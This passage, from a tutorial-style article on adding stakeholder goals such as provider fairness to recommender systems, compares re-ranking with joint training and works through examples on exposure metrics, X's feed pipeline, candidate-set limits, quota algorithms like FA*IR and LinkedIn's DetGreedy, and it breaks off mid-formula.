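# Adding stakeholder goals to a recommender: re-ranking its output or retraining it on a joint objective

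## Recommenders, their stakeholders and the two ways to add a goal

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for one person from a catalogue too large to browse. The items may be products in an online shop, films on a streaming service or posts in a social feed. Most recommenders rank items by predicting what the user will click, watch or buy. But other people also have a stake in the recommendations. A seller whose goods are never recommended makes few sales, and a job recommender can affect who ends up in which occupation.

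An operator who wants the system to serve such interests too can either leave the trained model unchanged and re-rank its output, or retrain the model on an objective that includes the new goal. The choice affects how accurate the recommendations remain and who has to maintain the goal when the model changes.

### From interaction log to ranked list

A recommender learns from its interaction log, the record of what users were shown and what they did. *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the log as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A cell holds 1 if the user has interacted with the item and 0 if not. Almost all cells hold 0. For example, the data from the gaming platform Steam prepared for the experiments in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cover 8,183 users and 1,196 games,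 and 99.12% of the cells hold 0.

The model has to estimate which of those zeros would turn into ones if the user saw the item. A common design gives every user and every item a vector, often of 64 numbers or so, and scores a pair by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. Training adjusts the vectors until the scores fit the log. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment*, use a standard training rule called Bayesian Personalized Ranking. It takes a user u, an item v⁺ from the user's history and a sampled item v⁻ from outside it, and minimizes the sum over many such triples of

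−ln σ( ŷ(u, v⁺) − ŷ(u, v⁻) )

where ŷ is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the item from the history scores 2 points higher than the other, the penalty is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the penalty is 2.13. Training therefore pushes the items people chose above the ones they did not.

The system makes a list by sorting items by score and showing the top few. On large platforms, earlier stages first cut the catalogue down to a candidate set of a few hundred or thousand items. The base model is the trained model that supplies the scores, before anyone adds a further goal. Scores from the rule above only rank items. Other base models predict the probability of a click, and their scores are calibrated when they equal the true probability.

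### What a model trained on clicks leaves out

The training penalty doesn't depend on who supplies an item, so it is the same whether a thousand top slots go to a thousand sellers or to one. How attention spreads across providers (the sellers, creators and publishers behind the items) is a by-product of the log, and logs are uneven. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (Mansoury, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, about 20% of the films have around 65% of the ratings. High ratings are also concentrated on the popular films, so both the number of ratings and their values lead a model trained on them to favour those films.

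This imbalance reinforces itself. The model has many examples of popular items and few of the rest, so it recommends the popular ones more. Users can only click on what they see, so the next log is even more skewed. Zhao and colleagues point out that small businesses may then fail to grow even when their products are about as good as the popular ones, and that sellers who earn nothing are likely to leave. Li, Cheng and colleagues write that optimizing for accuracy alone often leads to concentration on a few top providers.

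Some items are popular because people like them better, so concentration alone does not prove that other items are neglected. An item may have few clicks because users dislike it or because they have hardly seen it, and the log does not reliably show which.

Harm to the public is harder still to find in click data. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021) cites a University of Southern California study which found that Facebook tended to show job advertisements to whichever gender already dominated the occupation. A model can do this and still predict clicks well. Some of the people affected never use the system. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) counts the subjects of an item among the stakeholders, such as a community whose troubles a news article describes. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) adds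 children whose teachers choose books from a recommender, and government agencies that enforce laws against hiring discrimination.

### Multistakeholder recommendation

Companies had long weighed profit and supplier relations in their recommendations before a research group at DePaul University in Chicago gave the practice a name. In a 2016 workshop paper, *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Utility Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, Burke, Abdollahpouri and colleagues proposed measuring the benefit to each user, each supplier and the system's owner separately. They objected to the habit of applying "business rules" to a recommender's output, for instance to push new products, and argued that such considerations belong in the design of the whole system.

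Their own demonstration nevertheless adjusted the recommender's output. They simulated a pay-per-view film service with a million MovieLens ratings, split into 30-day periods, and treated each film's studio as its supplier. An ordinary recommender proposed 50 films for each user. A second step removed those with a predicted rating of 3 or less out of 5, moved films from studios that had not yet appeared to the front, and kept ten. The number of studios that appeared in anyone's list rose from 545 to 746. Total benefit to suppliers, measured by how often their films appeared, rose by 7.8%, while total benefit to users, measured by the number of recommended films they had rated above 3, fell by 3.8%.

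That trade-off looks good, though the experiment was an easy test. A studio counted as served after one appearance, so the gains shrank once few studios were left to add. The estimate of the loss to users also excluded films they had not rated, so it covers only a fraction of what the system recommended.

The field took shape the following year with *Recommender Systems As Multistakeholder Environments* (Abdollahpouri, Burke and Mobasher, 2017). (In 2025 Burke and colleagues dated the term to 2017, but the title of the 2016 paper already contains it.) Also in 2017, Burke's *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* distinguished fairness to the people who receive recommendations from fairness to providers. His example of fairness to providers was Etsy, an online market for crafts, which may want new sellers to get a reasonable share of recommendations even though fewer shoppers have visited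 them. Etsy's business model gives it a reason to do this even if no law requires it.

*Multistakeholder Recommendation*, a later survey by Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, borrows from management theory to define a stakeholder as anyone who can affect, or is affected by, the delivery of recommendations. This definition is very broad, and the survey concentrates on users, providers and the platform.

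In an ordinary recommender, if a user prefers item A to item B, A should get the higher score. In *Beyond Personalization*, Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019) drop this requirement for multistakeholder systems. Their scores serve only to order items, and B may come first because its seller needs the exposure.

### Re-ranking, joint training and changing the data

The 2016 filter is an early example of a re-ranking layer, also called post-processing, which reorders or rescores the base model's output without changing the model. The layer needs only the scores, the candidate set and some information about the items, such as who sells them. It can therefore work with almost any base model, and engineers can improve the two parts separately. Li, Feng and colleagues note that the layer is limited by the candidates it receives. It cannot promote small sellers' items if the candidate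 set contains none.

Joint training, or in-processing, puts the goal into the objective from which the model learns. In its simplest form the training minimizes

L = L(clicks) + λ · L(goal)

where L(clicks) is a penalty for poor predictions, such as the one given above, L(goal) is a penalty for missing the goal, and λ sets how much the goal counts. L(goal) might be the gap between the average exposure of large sellers' items and that of small sellers' items. With λ at 0 the base model comes back. With a larger λ the vectors themselves shift in favour of small sellers, and plain sorting then produces the list. A change of goal means training again, which Li, Cheng and colleagues count as the main drawback.

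A method that involves learning can still be a re-ranking method. Li, Cheng and colleagues freeze a base model and train a small neural network that adds a correction to each of the base model's scores. Because the base model doesn't change, their network is a re-ranking layer, though an unusually elaborate one.

A third option, pre-processing, changes the training data. Mansoury and colleagues replace each rating with its percentile among the ratings of the same item, which weakens the effect of high ratings being concentrated on popular items. Across six algorithms and four datasets, this spread exposure more evenly with negligible loss of accuracy. With this change, re-ranking could also reach comparable fairness from much shorter initial lists. The method needs ratings, so it can't be used on data that records only clicks.

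### Exposure, NDCG and the Gini index

Exposure is the attention that an item or provider receives. Platforms usually estimate it from positions in users' lists, because users look more at the top than at the bottom. A common formula gives position r the weight 1/log₂(r + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. A seller with first place in one user's list and third place in another's has an exposure of 1.5. Zhao and colleagues instead count appearances, which gives the same seller an exposure of 2.

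Definitions also differ in whether they adjust for catalogue size. Li, Cheng and colleagues add up the exposure of everything a provider offers, whereas Li, Feng and colleagues divide that total by the number of items. If the seller with a total exposure of 1.5 lists ten products, its average is 0.15. A rival whose single product is in first place on a single list has an exposure of 1, which is lower than the seller's total but well above its average.

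NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) measures how accurate a ranking is. It multiplies each item's relevance by the same position weights, adds up the results, and divides by the total for the best possible order. If a user would welcome two of three items and the system ranks them first and third, the total is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best order puts both at the top, for a total of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so NDCG is 1.5 / 1.63 = 0.92. Ranking them second and third lowers NDCG to 0.69.

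The Gini index measures how unequally providers share exposure. It is the sum of the absolute differences in exposure between all pairs of providers, counting each pair twice, divided by 2 × the number of providers × total exposure. For example, if four providers have exposures of 0, 4, 4 and 4, three pairs differ by 4. Counting each pair twice gives a sum of 24, the divisor is 2 × 4 × 12 = 96, and the index is 0.25. Equal shares would give 0. If one of the four had all the exposure, the index would be 0.75, and this maximum approaches 1 as the number of providers grows.

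Now suppose the exposures are 2, 2, 2 and 6. The Gini index is again 0.25, although every seller now gets some exposure and one dominates, whereas in the earlier market one seller got none. Li, Feng and colleagues warn against relying on a single score for this reason. They recommend a family of indices with an adjustable parameter α. Lower values make the index more sensitive to providers with too little exposure, and higher values make it more sensitive to those with a great deal. At α = 1, the market with the excluded seller scores 0.29 and the other 0.14, so the first looks twice as unequal. At α = 2, both score 0.17. On three real datasets, they found several pairs of fairness methods whose order reversed as α changed. Anyone who reports that a new layer "reduced inequality" should therefore specify which end of the distribution the goal concerned.

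### An example with two users and six slots

A small market is enough to compare the approaches by hand. Two users each get three slots. Each user's candidate set holds five items, three from large sellers and two from small ones, and the base model gives these click probabilities:

| | Large sellers | Small sellers |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 | 0.48, 0.40 |
| User 2 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.28 | 0.10, 0.09 |

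This example assumes that the scores are calibrated and that an item's position within the three slots doesn't affect clicks, so expected clicks are the sum of the probabilities shown. Ranking by clicks alone gives 0.60 + 0.55 + 0.50 = 1.65 expected clicks for user 1 and 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.28 = 1.18 for user 2, a total of 2.83. Small sellers get none of the six slots.

Ignoring position is a fairly safe simplification for measuring how exposure is shared. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports a rank correlation of at least 0.9 between Gini scores with and without position weights, where 1 would mean an identical order. The simplification is less safe for clicks, because real users click more often on whatever comes first.

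The platform now wants small sellers to have two of the six slots. This goal applies to small sellers as a group, so a system could meet it by giving both slots to the same shop. It also doesn't specify whether the two slots should come from one user's list or from both users' lists.

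## Choosing the stage of the pipeline at which to act

In the example above, each user's candidate set already held two items from small sellers. On a real platform, an earlier stage has to find such items in a huge catalogue, and it may miss them. An operator who wants small sellers to get a share of the slots therefore needs to know at which stage their items drop out.

Platforms use several stages because good models are slow. Zou and Sun (2025), in *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*, reviewed 228 papers that reported tests on live users. They note that a method which improves recommendations but takes minutes to return them is impractical. Companies therefore use fast, rough models to cut the catalogue down and save the slow, accurate ones for what is left. (Some newer systems, such as OneRec from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, replace most of the stages with one model.)

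### The stages of a large feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its For You feed, so outsiders can follow a post through it. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) does this for the September 2025 version.

When a user opens the feed, the system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some are from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from about 35 sources that retrieve posts in other ways, such as by matching them to the user's interests. An operator can help new creators at this stage by adding a source for their posts or by letting an existing source contribute more of them. Only this stage can bring in a post that the system would otherwise have missed, but the post must still outscore most of the other candidates to be seen.

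Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything more than 48 hours old. A filter suits a firm prohibition because no score can override it. However, it can't promote anything, and it can cancel a change made at the previous stage. For example, Bekavac and Mayer found new retrieval channels for "evergreen" content, X's term for posts it selects for extra distribution. These channels were off by default, and even when they are on, they can't get a three-day-old post into the main ranking because the age filter comes after them.

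A ranking model next predicts how the user would react to each remaining post. It produces 15 probabilities per post, including the chances of a like, a reply and a repost, so 1,700 posts would need about 25,000 predictions. An operator can retrain this model on a stakeholder goal, or have it predict something new that matters to a stakeholder. Training on the goal could push the predicted probability of a reply for favoured authors above the true figure, and the error would then affect every later step that uses the prediction. The mix of posts in the list is also hard to control at this stage, because most ranking models score one post at a time.

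A platform can move a goal from a later stage of the pipeline into the model. In 2023, X's code multiplied the scores of posts by authors with its paid check mark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 those multipliers were gone or out of use, but the ranking model took the author's check mark as an input. The check mark may now raise or lower a post's score, and the published code doesn't show by how much.

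The next step multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, call the predictions a forecasting task and the weights a judgement by the platform. In the 2023 code, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. A post with a 2% chance of a reply, 2% of a repost and 10% of a like would score 0.27 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.34. A post with chances of 0.2%, 3% and 30% would score 0.21 and rank below it. In August 2026, X published new weights, which lowered the reply weight to 5. If the other two weights had stayed the same, the posts would score 0.17 and 0.19, and the second would rank first.

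Changing a weight takes no retraining, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms often do it. But weights can only change how much each predicted reaction counts relative to the others. If none of the predictions relates to a seller's size, no set of weights will favour small sellers for being small.

Li and Gao found a related limit. They rebuilt the 2023 algorithm in a simulation, calibrated it on posts about the 2024 US election, and tried to reduce the exposure of posts that link to low-credibility websites. Replies make up 33% of the engagement with these posts, compared with 46% for high-credibility posts with the same total engagement. But changing the weights, even to favor replies, did little or widened the gap, because enough expected likes could still make up for the missing replies. A rule that cut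 a post's score unless the model predicted enough replies and quotes did reduce their exposure. The result held across 46 robustness checks, but these were all simulations, and real users might react differently.

X's 2025 code rescales the scores after the weighted sum. By default, posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 0.75 of their score, and so do replies. A reply from an unfollowed account gets both reductions and keeps 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of its score, so it needs a raw score about 1.8 times as high to match an ordinary post from a followed account. Facebook's demotions cut scores at this stage too. A re-ranking layer can also take the whole list into account, for instance to stop one seller from filling it.

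The last filters deal with safety. Four optional ones in the 2025 code remove posts that X's language model, Grok, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Because they run after ranking, they catch harmful posts from any source but cannot replace them with better ones. The system then inserts advertisements and about twenty other modules, such as suggested accounts, at fixed positions. A shop could reserve a similar module for new sellers, which would guarantee them a place on the page even for users with no interest in their products.

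### A re-ranker can only use the items it receives

If the first stage in the two-user example passed the re-ranker only the three items with the highest click probabilities for each user, all six would come from large sellers, and no re-ranking method could give small sellers a slot. With four items per user, each candidate set would include one item from a small seller. The platform could then reach its goal of two slots only by putting a small seller's item in each list, and user 2 would get an item with a 10% chance of a click instead of one with 28%. With all five items per user, the platform could also give both slots to small sellers in the list of user 1, who is much more likely to click on their items.

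At any scale, a provider can't get more exposure than it would by coming first in every candidate set that includes it. *Random Isn't Always Fair* (Bower, Lum and colleagues, 2022) gives the simplest case. If each user makes one request, a provider in only one user's candidate set can get at most one view, whatever the order.

Researchers often give re-rankers few candidates to choose from. In *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, the re-rankers filled 10 places from each user's top 25 items. This limit was meant to protect accuracy, since typical datasets contain very few relevant items per user and extending the candidates to the top 100 would mostly add items the user doesn't want. However, an item that the base model ranks below 25th for every user gets no exposure.

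Wang and Joachims (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, call a candidate set "irrecoverably unfair" when no later stage can make a fair list from it. Their example is an online shop whose first-stage model underrates small businesses' products, so too few of the relevant ones reach the second stage. In addition, many re-ranking methods aim to give each group exposure in proportion to its share of the candidates. If small businesses have only 5% of the candidates because the first stage underrated them, such a method treats 5% as their fair share.

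### When random order makes exposure less equal

Random order can concentrate exposure, although researchers often use it as the benchmark for equality. Bower and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, show this with an example of ten users and ten producers, A to J. Each user has a candidate set of four producers and looks only at the first one. Ranking by relevance puts a different producer first for each user, so every producer gets one view. But J is in all ten candidate sets, mostly in last place. If the system shuffles the sets, J has a one in four chance of coming first for each user, which gives it 2.5 views on average.

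| Producer | Candidate sets that include it | Views, ranked by relevance | Expected views, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| D to I | 3 each | 1 each | 0.75 each |
| J | 10 | 1 | 2.5 |

The Gini index rises from 0 to about 0.2. Shuffling gives every candidate in a set the same chance, so a producer's total exposure depends on how many sets it appears in.

This can happen on a real platform when the first stage finds too few candidates for some users and fills the gaps with popular items. These items are in many candidate sets but may not suit the users well. Ranking by relevance keeps them near the bottom, so shuffling the candidates moves them up.

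Bower and colleagues also ran a larger simulation with 2,000 users and 1,000 items. Each user had 40 candidates and looked at 10. Ten items of low relevance were far more likely than the rest to become candidates. With the candidates in random order, the most-viewed 1% of items received more than 20% of all views.

Their remedy is a re-ranking layer that takes account of how often an item is a candidate. It gives each item the weight

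α · exp(β · r) + 1 / (W + α)

where r is the item's predicted relevance, W is the number of candidate sets that include it, and α and β are settings. The layer then fills the list by lottery, one place at a time, with each item's chances proportional to its weight. When α is large, relevance dominates. As α approaches 0, the weight approaches 1/W, so an item in ten candidate sets has a tenth of the weight of an item in one. In the simulation, this brought the share of the top 1% of items down to 2%. A similar lottery that used relevance alone never got it below 6%.

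The simulation favoured this result because its designers made the most frequent candidates the least relevant. They write that random order also increased inequality in practice, but they publish no data from Twitter. They concede that under severe imbalance, changing the candidate sets may be the only remedy. Even so, they see reasons to act at the later stage. A platform draws candidates from many independent sources, and coordinating these could slow the system down or leave some users with too few candidates.

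### Guaranteeing enough items from each group

Wang and Joachims keep the existing first-stage model and change the candidate sets only by altering how many items it passes on from each group. The operator sets a target, such as an average of at least three relevant items from small sellers per request. The method then looks for the smallest number t such that the t highest-scoring items from small sellers meet the target.

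Nobody knows how many of those items are relevant, so the method estimates the number from past clicks. It corrects for position on the page by counting each click as 1 divided by the probability that the user saw the item, up to a maximum. For example, a click on an item that one user in 20 sees counts as 20. Because the estimate is noisy, the method subtracts a margin for error, which is wider when there are fewer data, and accepts a value of t only if the result still reaches the target.

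When many values of t are tested, one may pass by luck. Wang and Joachims offer two rules to prevent this. Suppose t can be at most 50 and the operator accepts a 10% risk of missing the target. The "union" rule divides that risk among the 49 values it tests, so each must pass at a risk of only about 0.2%. The "monotone" rule tests each value at the full 10% but accepts it only if all larger values also pass. Under either rule, the group's true average meets the target with a probability of at least 90%. This holds even if the first-stage model is biased against the group, although a worse model leads to a longer candidate set.

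Wang and Joachims tested the rules on 30,000 web search queries with simulated clicks. The disadvantaged group consisted of pages with no recorded clicks in the original data. They varied the amount of data and the accuracy of the model, and ran each setting 50 times. Only these two rules always selected enough relevant pages from both groups. Estimates from clicks without the margin for error fell short more often, especially for the disadvantaged group. The monotone rule needed fewer candidates than the union rule.

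The guarantee covers an average over all requests, so some users may still get no relevant items from the group. It also requires that every possible candidate had some chance of being visible in the past. The simulation met this condition by including the top 50 pages from each group in the rankings that produced the clicks. A platform that has rarely shown small sellers' items would have to start showing some before it could use the method. The final ranking model can still put all the new candidates at the bottom.

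Longer candidate sets also slow down the second stage. Wang and Joachims consider this an advantage because it gives the company a financial reason to improve its model and collect more data for the groups for which it predicts badly.

### Experiments without a retrieval stage

Recent tests of fairness methods give limited guidance on whether to re-rank or retrain. In the Steam data that Li, Feng and colleagues used, one ordinary recommender gave no exposure to 23 of 42 game publishers. Four re-ranking methods reduced that number to between 2 and 10, and four joint training methods reduced it to between 0 and 10. The researchers tuned every method to keep about 90% of the base model's NDCG, and the counts come from a single random seed. The ranges overlap too much to favour either approach.

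However, the recommender in this experiment had no retrieval stage and scored the whole catalogue for every user, so publishers missed out because their games scored too low. A retrieval stage would probably have removed some of those games before re-ranking began. The researchers had also merged 52 publishers with few games into one, so the counts don't show what happened to the smallest publishers.

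*Reproducing FACTER* (2026), which re-examines a fairness method for recommenders built on language models, deliberately leaves out retrieval. In one of its tests, the model ranks a candidate set made up of the relevant items and enough random ones to fill the remaining places. This isolates ranking quality, but it can't show how the method would perform after poor retrieval.

An operator can find the stage at which small sellers lose exposure by comparing their share of the catalogue, the candidate sets and the final lists. If their share falls from 30% of the catalogue to 5% of the candidate sets and is still 5% in the final lists, a better re-ranker won't help much.

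### X's 2026 code: one model and two separate adjustments

On January 20, 2026, X released the code of a rewritten For You feed, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised updates every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). Describing its May 2026 version, X (2026) writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A single transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, uses the user's history to predict 15 actions for each post. Four of these, such as blocking the author or reporting the post, are unwelcome and have negative weights, which lower the post's rank.

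A still larger release followed in August. It included the weights and made the published code roughly 10 to 15 times as large, according to Slashdot, which quoted the news site TechCrunch. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about those weights, counts about sixty predictions per post.

In the May version, the transformer is still just one of several stages. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix Retrieval uses user and post vectors to find posts from other accounts. Filters remove old posts and posts by blocked authors, among others. After the transformer and the weighted sum, one step lowers the scores of posts by an author who already has others among the candidates, and another rescales the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The system then sorts the posts, keeps the top ones and makes a final check for deleted posts, spam and violence.

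The step for repeated authors has to be separate because the transformer can use the user's history when it scores a post, but not the other candidates. It therefore can't lower a post's score when the same author already has three others near the top. X chose this design so that a post's score doesn't depend on which other posts are in the batch, which lets the system store and reuse scores.

Suppose one author has three posts with scores of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38, and another author has one post with a score of 0.30. Sorting by score puts the first author's posts in the top three places. If that author's second post keeps only half its score and the third a quarter (illustrative fractions, since X's description gives no figures), those scores drop to about 0.20 and 0.10, and the other author's post moves up to second place.

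The same difficulty applies to any goal about the mix of a list, such as "at least one item from a small seller on every page". Joint training could teach a model of this design to score small sellers' items higher in general, but the model couldn't check whether a particular list already included one. A platform that wanted a firm minimum would still need a step after scoring.

The adjustment for unfollowed accounts is different, because whether the user follows an author doesn't depend on the rest of the list. A transformer could learn how much each user prefers accounts they follow, and its predictions may already reflect this. X doesn't explain why it keeps a separate step. One likely advantage is that staff can change the balance between followed and unfollowed accounts without retraining the model. But no setting would help an unfollowed author whose posts Phoenix Retrieval had not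 returned.

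## Re-ranking the output: algorithms and a worked example

A re-ranking layer can apply a goal to each list separately or to many lists together. This choice affects how much recommendation quality is lost in meeting the goal and which users get worse recommendations. In the example with two users and six slots, ranking by clicks alone gives large sellers all six slots and yields 2.83 expected clicks. The platform wants small sellers to have two of the slots.

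### Two ways to fill the two slots

Suppose first that each list must contain one item from a small seller. User 1 then gets an item with a 48% chance of a click instead of one with 50%, which lowers expected clicks by 0.02. User 2 gets an item with a 10% chance instead of one with 28%, which lowers them by 0.18. The total loss is 0.20 expected clicks.

If the goal covers both lists together, the platform can place small sellers' items wherever doing so loses the fewest expected clicks. A second such item in user 1's list has a 40% chance of a click and replaces one with a 55% chance, a loss of 0.15 expected clicks. Changing user 2's list would lose 0.18, so the platform puts both items in user 1's list, for a total loss of 0.17. In the table, bold marks items from small sellers.

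| Rule | User 1 | User 2 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks alone | 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.28 | 2.83 |
| One in each list | 0.60, 0.55, **0.48** | 0.60, 0.30, **0.10** | 2.63 |
| Two across both lists | 0.60, **0.48**, **0.40** | 0.60, 0.30, 0.28 | 2.66 |

Setting a goal across all lists never loses more clicks than splitting the same total into a goal for each list, because any solution that meets every list's goal also meets the total. But here the solution that loses fewer clicks takes the whole loss from user 1's list, and user 2 never sees a small seller. A platform that wants every shopper to discover new sellers may prefer a goal for each list, even though it loses another 0.03 clicks.

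### The bonus as the price of the goal

The layer can find the solution that loses less total score without comparing the two lists, by adding a bonus of 0.16 to the score of every small seller's item and sorting as usual. User 1's two small-seller items then score 0.64 and 0.56, while the large sellers' items stay at 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, so both small-seller items reach the top three. User 2's small-seller items rise only to 0.26 and 0.25, too low to displace the item at 0.28.

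To see why this works, let n be the number of slots that go to small sellers. The platform wants the most clicks subject to n ≥ 2. Now replace that requirement with a reward of μ for each slot above two and a charge of μ for each slot below:

expected clicks + μ · (n − 2)

This expression is the Lagrangian of the problem, and μ is its multiplier. Each item from a small seller now contributes its click probability plus μ, and every other item contributes just its click probability. The two lists no longer depend on each other, so sorting each one by these contributions maximizes the expression.

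With μ = 0.16, sorting gives small sellers two slots and yields 2.66 expected clicks, so the expression equals 2.66. No other pair of lists gives the expression a higher value. Any pair that meets the goal has a reward of zero or more, so its expected clicks can't exceed 2.66. The sorted lists are therefore the best that meet the goal.

The multiplier measures the clicks the platform gives up for the last slot it gives to a small seller. In this market, the platform would lose 0.02, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.21 clicks on the four possible slots for small sellers. Small sellers get every slot where this loss is smaller than the bonus. Any bonus between 0.15 and 0.18 therefore gives them exactly two slots, and three slots would require a bonus between 0.18 and 0.21. With a bonus of 0.16, the total loss is 0.17 clicks rather than 2 × 0.16, because the platform loses only 0.02 clicks on one of the two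 slots.

An operator can fix the bonus or the target number of slots, but not both. If the bonus is fixed, the number of slots changes whenever the candidates or their scores change, so holding that number at a target requires adjusting the bonus continually. The bonus is in units of clicks only if the scores are calibrated. If a new base model produced scores ten times as large, a bonus of 0.16 would have almost no effect.

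### Greedy selection within one list

Many re-rankers fill a list one place at a time and adjust the scores after each choice. The idea comes from search engines, where a query such as "jaguar" can have several meanings and a good page of results covers more than one. In the shop, a similar rule can favour items from sellers that are not yet in the list.

Liu and Burke (2018), in *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking*, adapted a search method of this kind to providers. At each step, their algorithm adds the item v with the highest value of

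P(v | u) + λ · τ(u) · w(v)

where P(v | u) is the base model's estimate of user u's interest in the item. The term w(v) is a positive weight if the item's provider is not yet in the list and 0 if it is. The setting λ controls the overall strength of the bonus, and τ(u) adjusts it to the user. People whose past ratings are spread over many providers have a high τ, so their lists change more than those of people who are loyal to a few.

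In this version of the example, the large and small sellers are the two providers, τ is 1 for both users, and whichever group is missing from a list gets a bonus of 0.16. For user 1, the algorithm chooses the item at 0.60, then the small seller at 0.48 + 0.16 = 0.64, and then the item at 0.55. User 2's best small seller scores only 0.26 and stays out, so small sellers get one slot across the two lists. A bonus of 0.19 gives them one slot in each list and loses 0.20 clicks. However large the bonus, user 1 never gets both small sellers, because the bonus disappears once the list contains one.

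This method needs little computation. Choosing 10 items from 100 candidates takes fewer than 1,000 score calculations. However, it doesn't guarantee any provider a place, and the right λ depends heavily on the base model. When Liu and Burke allowed NDCG to fall by 5% on a set of film ratings, they needed a λ of 0.06 with one base model and 6.94 with another. They had assigned the films to ten invented providers at random, so this test could not show whether the personal weight τ helps users who prefer certain providers.

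### Quotas by position

A platform that needs a firm minimum of favoured items in every list can set quotas for the top one, top two, top three and so on. This prevents a re-ranker from meeting an overall quota by putting all the favoured items at the bottom.

*FA*IR* (2017) derives its quotas from a statistical test. Suppose the target share of a protected group, such as women in a list of job candidates, is p. The test compares the list with a lottery that picks a woman for each place with probability p. It rejects the list if the lottery would put that few women or fewer in the top i places at most 10% of the time. With p = 0.5, the lottery puts no women in the top three 12.5% of the time, so a list with none there is acceptable. It puts none in the top four only 6.25% of the time, so the top four must include at least one woman.

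The test applies at every position, so a fair list has many chances to fail by luck. FA*IR therefore uses a stricter threshold for each test. For a list of 100 with p = 0.5, a threshold of about 2% per test keeps the overall risk of rejecting a fair list at 10%.

The algorithm first works out the minimum number of protected candidates for each position, then sorts the protected candidates and the others into two queues. At each position, it takes the best protected candidate if the quota requires one, and otherwise the best remaining candidate from either queue. If each queue has enough candidates to fill the list, the result meets the quotas. It also minimizes the largest gap in score between a candidate left out and a lower-scoring one included, among all lists that meet the quotas and keep each group in its own order. Choosing k candidates from n takes time proportional to n + k log k,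 little more than ordinary sorting.

These quotas can be well below the target share. With a target of one half, the unadjusted test requires only three women in the top ten. Chance could explain that shortfall in one list, but a re-ranker that always supplied the minimum would leave women at 30% of every top ten. In very short lists, the quotas may have no effect. With a target of one third, they require no small seller until the sixth place, so both three-item lists in the example would pass even with no small sellers.

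LinkedIn's quotas follow the target more closely. In LinkedIn Talent Search, which recruiters use to find job candidates, the goal was to show men and women in the same proportions as among the candidates who match the search. In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) required each group's count in the top k to lie between p · k rounded down and rounded up, where p is the group's share of matching candidates. If 40% of the matching candidates are women, the top ten must contain four women.

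The algorithm that LinkedIn deployed, DetGreedy, fills one position at a time:

1. If any group is about to fall below its minimum, take the highest-scoring candidate from those groups.
2. Otherwise, take the highest-scoring candidate from the groups that have not reached their maximum.

With a target of one third, DetGreedy gives the small sellers in the example the third place in each list, with a loss of 0.20. It always meets the minimums when there are up to three groups and enough candidates from each. With four or more groups it can fail, because several groups may need the same place to meet their minimums.

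Geyik and colleagues therefore designed versions that look ahead. Suppose three groups have targets of 55%, 30% and 15%, and hold five, three and one of the first nine places. They already meet their minimums for the top ten. The 55% group must have a sixth member by place 11, but the 15% group doesn't need a second until place 14. The cautious version therefore gives the tenth place to the 55% group, even if the 15% group has a better candidate.

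Another version, DetConstSort, adds a candidate whenever a group's minimum rises, then moves the candidate up past lower-scoring ones as long as none of them drops below the lowest position its group's minimum allows. Geyik and colleagues proved that it meets the minimums for any number of groups. In simulations with millions of random ranking tasks, DetGreedy kept the highest NDCG but missed more minimums as the number of groups grew.

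LinkedIn tested DetGreedy for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom received re-ranked results. The share of searches that met the minimums for gender rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100 results, the less well represented gender rose from roughly 77% of its target share to 99%. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates accepted changed significantly, and LinkedIn extended the method to all recruiters.

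This is strong evidence that a quota can work on a large live service without upsetting its customers, but it doesn't show that more women were hired. The target was also based on the people who matched the search, so the layer could not correct for qualified women the search had missed.

Geyik and colleagues chose re-ranking partly because the system removes some candidates after the model runs, such as people who already work for the recruiter's company, and this can upset a balance that the model has achieved. They therefore put the re-ranking layer at the end of the pipeline and describe it as a "fail-safe" that training on better data or a fairer objective could complement.

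### Lotteries over rankings

Always sorting by score can turn a small difference in relevance into a large difference in exposure. Suppose items from two shops have click probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48 when users see them, and the top two places have exposure weights of 1 and 0.63. The first item then gets 59% more exposure although it is only 4% more relevant.

A lottery can bring the two closer together. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018), Singh and Joachims let the layer choose P(i, r), the probability that item i appears in position r. It maximizes

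sum over all i and r of relevance(i) · weight(r) · P(i, r)

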